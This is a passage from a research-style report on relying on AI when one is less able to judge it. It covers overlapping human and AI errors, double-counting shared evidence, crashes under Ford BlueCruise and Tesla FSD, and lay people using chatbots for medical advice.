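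Participants later did better on their own when the chatbot had asked guiding questions instead of giving answers, though the questions slowed them down at the time. Someone who only needs to know whether one story is true may reasonably prefer the answer.

### Questions that only one side finds hard

AI often fails on tasks that people find easy and succeeds on tasks that they find hard, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". As a result, people and AI fail on fewer of the same questions. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" to a Japanese quiz question, while GPT-4o often answered "torch". In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), over 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed them more than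 92% of the time.

People and AI systems that are equally accurate can also fail on different questions. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), people and Gemini 3 Pro each correctly answered about 82% of questions that required searching through collections of documents. The questions they got right matched only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. In the Korean mathematics test, some models missed mainly the problems that examinees found hard, while others with almost the same score missed ones that examinees found easy. Extra reasoning sometimes caused mistakes on easy problems. Of 204 problems that fewer than 60% of examinees had missed, one model got 11 wrong when it used reasoning, though it had solved them without it.

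A weak correlation between what people and an AI find difficult doesn't always mean that the AI can help. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026), people and models answered questions about how objects move in videos, and the correlation in difficulty was only 0.38. On the videos that people found hardest, they were right 31% of the time because they had been misled. The model V-JEPA2 was right on 50% of those videos, which is close to what guessing would achieve.

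AI errors on easy tasks should do less harm to weak users, who are competent at those tasks and can notice when an answer is wrong. But people who see an AI fail at something easy might also stop using it for harder work that it does well, whereas those who see it fail only at hard things should become careful about those.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, of which it failed one, three or five. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

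People bid less the more failures they had seen, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more, since earlier studies had found that people rate a system as less accurate when it fails at something easy.

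Participants also reacted rather weakly to the number of failures they saw. If the tool keeps failing at the rate they saw, going from one failure in ten to five should cut the value of a chance to earn 50 cents by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. That comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could. Average bids also can't show whether people avoided the tool on the kind of diagram where they had seen it fail. If they lowered their opinion of it equally for every kind of diagram, they would rely on it too little where it was good and too much where it was bad.

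### Counting the same evidence twice

When an AI gives the answer a person already had in mind, the person becomes more confident. This is reasonable if the AI had different evidence, but if both relied on the same evidence, their agreement is much weaker support for the answer. Treating it as independent confirmation counts that evidence twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that shows how much it matters whether a doctor's and an AI's errors are independent. A disease affects one person in 1,000. The doctor flags 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, and the AI flags people at the same rates. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags them, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient and their errors are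 independent, the chance is 83.1%.

Now suppose the AI uses the same evidence as the doctor and always flags the same patients. Its flag adds no information, so the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who assumed the two judgments were independent would think it was 83%. Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit. If the AI repeats the doctor's verdict half the time and judges independently the other half, the chance after two flags is only about 11%.

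Amin and colleagues' general model has a person estimating some unknown quantity. Their evidence is made up of many small clues, and so is the AI's. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* the precision of the person's own evidence and *a* that of the AI's, where higher precision means less error. Let *s* be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Amin and colleagues call *s* "overlap", but it measures shared evidence and not shared weakness. The person's expected squared error when working alone is 1/(*p* + *h*). If they use the AI and wrongly treat its evidence as independent, it becomes:

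expected error = 1/(*p* + *h* + *a*) + 2*sa*/(*p* + *h* + *a*)²

The first term is the error the person would have if all of the AI's evidence were new to them. The second is the error added by shared evidence, which arises partly because the AI has less to add and partly because the person counts some clues twice.

Suppose that *p*, *h* and *a* all equal 1. The person's expected error is 0.50 without the AI. If the person also has 20% of the AI's clues, using the AI reduces the error to 0.38. If they have 80% of its clues, the error rises to 0.51, so they would do better to ignore the AI. Someone who allowed for the shared clues could use that same AI to reduce their error to 0.47.

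In this model, the AI always helps if the person already knows less than half of its evidence. If the person knows more than half, the AI helps only when *a* exceeds (2*s* − 1)(*p* + *h*), and a weaker AI does harm. Weak users have little evidence that the AI could share, so if the AI has more than twice as much evidence as they do, most of it must be new to them, and double counting can't outweigh the benefit. The danger is greater when the AI knows little more than the user and learned it from the same place, as when someone reads the one popular web page about a rare condition and then asks a chatbot that learned about the condition from that page.

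The model assumes that people know how accurate the AI is and are mistaken only about its independence. Real users may be wrong about both.

The trivia teams made errors of this kind. When a team's first answer was wrong and one agent agreed with it while the other had the right answer, the team failed to switch in 20 of 31 cases. When neither agent had backed the wrong answer, teams missed only 2% of their chances to switch. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Correlation neglect would produce much the same pattern, so the tournament results can't distinguish between the two.

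Checking one chatbot's answer against another's may not provide independent evidence. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different developers gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because they had learned from the same texts. In the Colombian law test, by contrast, only 5 of the 305 questions were answered wrongly by all 15 models, and about two-thirds were answered correctly by some models and wrongly by others. Asking a second model would often have exposed an error there, but a user without legal training would still have had to work out which model was right.

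The choice of second model matters. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared the failures of 12 models on everyday common-sense traps. The five pairs with the most similar failures all consisted of weaker models that anyone can download, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. If someone checks one free model against another and they agree, that may therefore be very weak evidence that the answer is right.

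## Driver assistance at night, in glare and with impaired drivers

A car's cameras need the same light as its driver's eyes, so darkness, low sun and fog can hinder both at once. The driver is also less able to catch a mistake than someone reading a chatbot's reply, because a car that misses a hazard carries on as before, and the driver may have only a few seconds to spot the hazard.

Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows behind slower traffic. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, brakes when a collision is close and the driver hasn't reacted enough. It also works in manual driving and normally turns on when the car starts. Drivers choose whether to use partial automation on each stretch of road, so its use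 can show whether they rely on the car more when they are driving badly.

### Two crashes at motorway speed

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary cars at night. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. Three people died, none of them in the Fords. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

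| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 pm | 3:16 am |
| Ford's speed (limit) | 74.7 mph (70) | 72.4 mph (45, in roadworks) |
| State of the Ford driver | No signs of intoxication | Estimated blood alcohol of 0.14–0.19 g/dL; cannabis also found |
| Likely distraction | Navigation screen | Mobile phone |
| Clear view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, or less if traffic hid it |

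The Ford driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the navigation screen for four seconds and at the road for one, split across three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. The drunk driver was the man in the stopped Honda, whose blood alcohol was about four times the 0.08 g/dL at which Texas presumes intoxication. He may have stopped in the middle lane because he was drunk, but investigators couldn't establish the reason.

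The NTSB found that the Ford driver had adequate opportunity to identify the Honda as a hazard and start to avoid it. The road was straight and lit, some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and a driver further ahead had changed lanes in time. An attentive driver could therefore probably have avoided the crash, although the NTSB found only that the Ford driver had adequate opportunity to start avoiding the Honda.

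In Philadelphia, the Ford driver was impaired. A picture from the car's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Another car had just swerved around the two stopped vehicles and may have hidden them from her until late. The NTSB concluded that she too had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and start to avoid it, and attributed her failure to do so to impairment, distraction and speeding. Speeding gave her less time with a clear view. At the 45 mph limit she would have had nearly 8 seconds, which the investigators considered enough for an attentive driver. Newsday reported in March 2026 that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

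The San Antonio driver was sober and had driven his Mach-E for more than 11,000 miles. Investigators attributed his inattention to overreliance on BlueCruise, so the automation seems to have made him worse at watching the road. The worry about weak users is the reverse, that their weakness leads them to rely on AI. The Philadelphia driver fits that worry better because she was impaired whether or not BlueCruise was on, but nobody knows whether drinking played a part in her switching it on. Investigators could not interview her or find out how well she knew the system.

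### Judging a stopped car at night

A driver who sees a vehicle far ahead on a fast road must still judge whether it is moving. According to the NTSB, the main cue in San Antonio would have been looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. Looming is a poor early warning because it is weakest when the driver has the most time to act. A distant object's image grows at a rate roughly proportional to the closing speed divided by the square of the distance. For a driver approaching at a steady 75 mph, the Honda's image was growing about 16 times faster at 3 seconds away than at 12 seconds away, when it first came into view.

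Hazards are harder to notice when they are unexpected, and few drivers expect a stationary car in the middle of a quiet motorway. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half of the scenes contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed a little under half a second. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones.

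Looking away from the road slows drivers' reactions even after they look back. In a simulator study that the NTSB also cites, William Horrey and Christopher Wickens made hazards appear about 2.5 seconds from collision, just after drivers returned their eyes to the road. Drivers who had been looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed.

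### Why the cars did not brake

Radar doesn't need light, but it has trouble with stationary objects because software can mistake road signs, overpasses and bridge supports for parked cars. To avoid needless braking at high speed, Ford designed its adaptive cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. The owner's manual warns of limitations in general but does not mention this one.

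Emergency braking on the Mach-E has no such cut-off, but it needs high confidence from the radar and camera combined. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary car at night at high speed. The data from Philadelphia are consistent with this. The camera registered no threat. The combined system first registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, about 49 feet away, with too little confidence to brake. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react.

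The NTSB concluded that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could do. The Mach-E had performed well in tests by the US government, by Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, and by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. But in the emergency braking tests, the car approached a stopped vehicle at no more than 25 mph in the US and 50 mph in Europe. A buyer could not have told from those ratings how the car would perform at 75 mph.

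Drivers and driver-assistance systems can thus both miss a stopped car on a motorway, because such cars are rare. A driver who almost never meets one needs strong evidence before seeing it. Engineers know that most stationary radar echoes are harmless, so they also make the system require strong evidence before it reacts. This avoids many false alarms, but makes both the driver and the system more likely to miss a car that really is in the lane. Adding radar to a human driver therefore helps less than one might expect from two such different sensors.

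### Emergency braking in the dark

Pedestrian braking has shown the same weakness. In a 2022 study of real crashes, IIHS found that cars with the feature hit pedestrians 27% less often overall, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. That study covered older cars, and performance has since come to vary widely between models. When IIHS tested three small SUVs in the dark in 2025, two hit an adult-sized dummy in more than 80% of runs, while the third avoided it in all but one. Failure in the dark therefore depends partly on design, so the overlap with human drivers' weakness at night can change.

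Manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit some form of emergency braking to almost all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A 2024 standard from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must come on but need not prevent the crash. Cars must also avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes these requirements as also applying at night with dipped headlights.

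Braking can save lives even when a car can't stop in time. The NTSB calculated that a car needs about 146 feet to stop from 62 mph. If the same car were going 74 mph and started braking 146 feet from an obstacle, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. Investigators cite crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. The new standard would have required the Ford in Philadelphia to avoid the stopped car altogether at 45 mph.

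The standard was due to apply to most vehicles from September 2029. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying this until September 2031 (Perez, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, 2026). The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

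### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is partial automation despite its name, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether this software works.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months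 earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is typically the stage before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Among other things, it asked for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The inquiry still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

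The letter is relevant to whether users can detect the AI's errors. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. It asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked whether various public statements were accurate, including Elon Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

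Drivers can usually see fog and low sun, but without a clear warning they have little way to tell how much these conditions have affected the car's cameras. A driver who finds the glare tolerable may assume the cameras are still working well, and one who is dazzled may hope that they are working better than their own eyes.

The inquiry is weaker evidence about ordinary darkness, because NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear and gave darkness as an example of something headlights may clear. We also can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, since nobody has published how many miles these cars drove in fog or glare. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

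Comparisons between manufacturers are even less reliable. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while Ford had reported 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmitted. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. The NTSB concluded that the federal database probably misses many crashes.

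### When drivers switch automation on

Drivers seem to use automation less in demanding traffic. If they relied on it where they were weak, they would use it more there, as well as in the dark and when tired or drunk. In a study published in 2023, Joel Cooper and colleagues followed drivers of partially automated cars for six to eight weeks. The researchers had advised them to use the automation on interstate motorways whenever it seemed safe. The drivers did so more than 70% of the time, but they tended to take over when driving became more demanding.

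Darkness also makes little difference to how much drivers use partial automation, as far as anyone has measured. A Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study of 47 vehicles found that drivers used it mostly on motorways, with no sizeable difference by time of day. A sample of that size could miss a modest difference, and time of day is only a rough guide to how tired or sober a driver is. Still, a strong tendency to use automation more after dark should have shown up.

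This is the opposite of the crowd-counting experiment, in which people gave an algorithm's advice more weight as the task got harder. A plausible reason is that drivers in heavy traffic trust themselves more than the car, since most believe they can drive, whereas people guessing the size of a crowd have little skill to rely on. Lee and Moray's plant operators also took over when they trusted themselves more than the automation.

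FSD, BlueCruise and similar systems are therefore probably more accurate when people use them than they would be on an average road. Motorways have clear lane markings and no crossing traffic, so the systems are more accurate where people rely on them more, and the covariance in the formula for reliance-weighted accuracy is positive. The remaining risk is a rare failure on an easy road, when the driver may have stopped watching.

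The research the NTSB reviewed suggests that this is common. Several studies found drivers more likely to handle phones or other devices, and to look away for longer, under partial automation than when driving manually. In an IIHS survey, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the manufacturer. Experience can make this worse, because drivers trust the car more after each uneventful trip. Some drivers in another study noticed the hazard ahead and still waited for the car to deal with it, so better detection alone would not have saved them. However, Cooper and colleagues found no significant rise in fatigue among drivers using automation.

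Night vision and reaction times tend to decline with age, so older drivers might rely on automation more, but the evidence is mixed. Research on older Australians found little regular use, while older drivers in a training study kept automation on for longer at a time. They may have found it more useful, or they may have been slower to take over. Age is also a poor measure of how badly someone drives.

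The worry is most serious for drunk and drowsy drivers. Because they may hand control to the car without doubting themselves, neither self-confidence nor traffic conditions would predict what they do. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has a study on whether drowsy drivers switch automation on, which would test part of this directly. Data recorded by the cars are unlikely to settle the question. The Mach-E's driver-facing camera is not designed to detect drowsiness or impairment. Ford's separate drowsiness detector relies on how unsteadily the driver steers, so it has nothing to measure once BlueCruise takes over the steering.

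It is well documented that drivers and cars do badly in some of the same conditions, especially with stationary vehicles at speed in the dark, and probably in glare and fog. It is not documented that weak drivers switch automation on more than other people do, or more than they themselves do at their best. The Philadelphia crash shows that an impaired driver can be using automation when it fails, but not that impaired drivers seek it out.

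It is also unclear what drunk drivers would do without partial automation. Drivers in general would steer for themselves with emergency braking still on, and an IIHS study of Nissans and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2019 found that adding partial automation did not lower crash rates. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for drunk drivers. The automation may well steer better than someone with twice the legal limit of alcohol in their blood. But if having it leads that person to drive home instead of calling a taxi, it does harm even when it steers better than they would.

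### Watching the driver and limiting the car

BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to check where the driver is looking, and warns the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road. In 2024, a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the count. The San Antonio driver received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before impact. He then kept glancing up briefly, and the system classed him as attentive for the last five seconds. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact.

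Euro NCAP sets a stricter rule for its top rating. The system must detect when the driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Under this rule, the San Antonio driver would have been due another warning before he hit the Honda. He might not have acted on it, since he heeded the first two only briefly.

The investigation of the Philadelphia driver found a different problem, which is that the system can record drivers as watching the road when they are looking at a phone. Her eyes pointed towards the windscreen for the last five seconds, and the system recorded her as watching the road. Investigators put someone in the same posture in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel, and the system recorded him as watching the road too.

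The NTSB recommended that Ford close both gaps in its new vehicles and that NHTSA require monitoring that meets this standard in every new car with partial automation. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for design guidelines for these systems, including maximum speeds based on what the systems can handle.

Limits on where and how fast a system operates don't depend on the driver's attention, so they are especially useful for weak drivers. Ford restricts hands-free BlueCruise to approved motorways, which the NTSB called beneficial. But hands-free driving remained available in roadworks, and the hands-on mode worked on most marked roads at up to 113 mph. Even with the car's speed-limit function on, drivers could set a cruising speed 20 mph over the limit. They could also turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

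The NTSB therefore asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to set speed tolerances according to the traffic, the road and the system's abilities. The first change would not have altered either crash, because emergency braking was on in both. A lower speed might have altered the Philadelphia crash, because it would have given the driver and the sensors more time.

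None of this reliably catches a drunk driver who is looking straight ahead. To address that, the NTSB repeated its 2022 recommendation that all new vehicles be able to detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Locking only the automation would still let a drunk person steer by hand. Congress had told regulators to issue a rule on such technology by November 2024. NHTSA missed that deadline and still had no date for a final rule when the NTSB published its report in March 2026.

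Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Ford also pointed out that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol, and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Ford's point about defects does not contradict the NTSB, which criticized how Ford designed BlueCruise to work.

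## Members of the public seeking medical advice from chatbots

A chatbot usually learns about a patient's symptoms only from what the patient types, whereas a car with driver assistance has its own cameras. A patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave out the important ones, and the chatbot can then miss a disease that it would have recognised from a full description.

### The Oxford experiment

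In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to respond as if they had fallen ill at home. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that would count as correct.

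The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to use a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. The researchers also put the scenarios and questions directly to the three models.

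| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's 47% comes from Heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a news report on the experiment. People using their own sources were clearly better at naming a relevant condition than people with a chatbot, and about 1.6 times as likely to name one of the more dangerous possibilities. All four groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care. They did better than the 20% expected from guessing but chose wrongly more than half the time, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

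For these participants, a 2024 chatbot was no better than the real alternative and in one respect worse. But the NHS website is a good alternative, and people in countries without an equivalent might have gained more from a chatbot. The scenarios also described common conditions that many people would recognise. Participants in the chatbot groups had to use one, so the experiment can't show who would choose to rely on a chatbot.

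The 60-point difference between the models alone and the people using them probably overstates how much medical understanding was lost. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so longer answers had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition may well have named more.

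### What users leave out

Accuracy fell at two stages. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their scores when they had the whole scenario. This accounts for about 26 of the 60 points lost. The other 34 or so were lost when participants left out a relevant condition that the chatbot had mentioned.

To see what had gone wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. In seven of these, the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. In a conversation about gallstones, the user never said where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

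Two other participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One of them also said the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The scenario was a bleed on the brain, and a sudden, severe headache is a classic warning sign of one.

Bean and colleagues present this as a model giving opposite advice to very similar messages. One missing word may equally explain the difference. One pair of conversations isn't enough to tell which, because a chatbot can also answer the same message differently on different occasions. In either case, a doctor would have asked how the headache began.

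The models made some of the errors themselves. In two conversations, a model made correct suggestions and then added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a user in Britain part of a US phone number and recommended Australia's emergency line. Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

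### Why better models may not close the gap

A little algebra shows why omissions matter even when the model is very good. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a* if the user mentions the decisive symptom and with a lower probability *b* if they don't. If the user mentions it with probability *q*, then:

accuracy for that user = *b* + *q*(*a* − *b*)

In a hypothetical case, a knowledgeable user mentions the decisive symptom 90% of the time and a less knowledgeable user mentions it 50% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time when told the symptom and 40% when not, the knowledgeable user gets right answers 76% of the time and the other user 60%. With a better AI that is right 95% and 45% of the time, those figures rise to 90% and 70%, so the gap between the users grows from 16 points to 20.

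These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a new model improves more on full descriptions than on incomplete ones. A model that asks about the missing symptom has a different effect because it raises *q*. If its questions got the less knowledgeable user to mention the symptom 80% of the time, that user would get right answers 85% of the time, only five points behind the other user.

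Experiments with simulated patients support part of this account. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. This failure and anchoring, in which the model sticks to an early idea, both became much more common when the simulated patient had low literacy and described symptoms vaguely or misleadingly.

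But simulated patients can be poor stand-ins for people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, the model named a relevant condition 61% of the time, nearly twice as often as people did. It also had trouble with different scenarios than people did. *MedRoundsQA* therefore gives good evidence that models handle poor descriptions badly, but it can't show how often people who know little about medicine write such descriptions.

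A user can also pass on a mistaken belief to the AI. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Some of the written cases mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this made the tool's advice far more likely to change (odds ratio about 12), mostly towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but the direction is clear. Someone whose relatives have wrongly told them not to worry may get the same false reassurance from the AI.

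### Newer models, with and without users

The models in the Oxford experiment are long out of date. In a later comparison covered by Heise's *Medicine* and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 97.4% of US medical licensing questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 scored 88% on realistic health conversations. But gaps in the models' medical knowledge were not the main problem in the Oxford experiment. Some models scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right.

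*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own first description and the tidy case summaries used in most tests. A model can do very well on these summaries even if nobody has checked how it handles patients' own descriptions.

Progress is also less clear in triage, which is advice on how urgently to seek care. In the test of ChatGPT Health, the tool recognised well-known emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care for 65% of cases that people could have managed at home, according to *CARE-Bench* (2026). In *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, the best of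 16 ChatGPT models got 78% of triage decisions right, and newer models were not better overall.

These failure rates may partly reflect how researchers asked the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a response to the ChatGPT Health test, argues this in its title. Written cases with fixed answer options also differ from a conversation in which the user can reply.

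The largest study of real users is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their own symptoms with an AI based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the AI. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and left the user to decide what to mention. The other four drew out more information, either by working through the questions doctors learn to ask or by choosing their own questions.

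Two weeks later, participants could report any diagnosis a clinician had given them. In all, 1,228 people reported one, some of them at the outset. The AI counted as right if that diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The versions that drew out more information were about 28% more accurate on average than the ordinary one. Whether they used the standard medical questions (78% accurate) or their own (72%) made no reliable difference. Breda and colleagues add that all the major consumer chatbots still leave the user to lead the conversation.

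This is good evidence that a chatbot can make up for some of what users don't know to mention, but weaker evidence about the people with the most at stake. The accuracy figures cover only participants who had seen a clinician, so they leave out anyone who couldn't. Some participants started with a diagnosis and may have known from long experience which symptoms to describe.

People also seem willing to answer the questions. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues, also at Google, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of it adapted to ask for missing details. Participants, who weren't told which was which, rated the adapted version as more helpful and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, people valued being asked for details even when this delayed the answer by several turns. But the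 researchers measured what people preferred, not whether the answers were right.

Studies like these may miss the least confident users. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a primary care clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 100 patients completed a conversation with Google's AI. Of these patients, 55% were extremely confident about filling out medical forms on their own, and 37% already used chatbots several times a week.

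It is therefore still unknown whether the gap between models alone and people using them has narrowed. Chatbots can get better descriptions from users by asking for them, but Breda and colleagues scored the AI's list of diagnoses, not what the user concluded from it. More than half of the loss in the Oxford experiment happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with 2026 models.

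### Whether people can tell a good medical answer from a bad one

In the Oxford experiment, the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The models' scores when tested alone suggest that a clear recommendation would often have helped participants more than a list.

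Participants could spot some mistakes. They tended to be more confident in their choice of care level when it was correct. One user corrected a model that had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, and reached the right answer. Another seems to have deliberately withheld some information and then used it to test the model's suggestions. This is a sensible method for anyone who knows which facts would distinguish one illness from another.

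Participants' overall opinion of chatbots was a worse guide to how much the chatbots had helped them. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at naming conditions and no better at choosing care. Participants never learned the right answers, so they had little reason to revise a good impression.

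*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested lay judgment more directly by showing 300 people answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform and others from an AI. Physicians had sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy.

Participants couldn't reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones as about equal to the doctors'. The inaccurate AI answers included potentially harmful advice and advice to seek unnecessary medical attention, but participants were about as willing to follow them as the doctors' answers.

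Participants do seem to have rated the less accurate answers somewhat lower, since only the accurate ones were rated above the doctors'. They may also have given doctors lower ratings for short or blunt replies, in which case an AI answer could match a doctor's rating without being rated very highly. The AI was GPT-3, an early language model, according to JikGuard's *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors*. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they also write more fluently, so there is little reason to expect the remaining mistakes to be easier to spot.

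A correct answer can also be hard to act on. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who wrote only "I feel dizzy" to ChatGPT-5.5 in May 2026. The reply contained relevant medical information but did not make it easy to see what to do next. The user would need emergency care if they also had weakness on one side of the body, but might need no care if they had skipped a meal and soon felt better.

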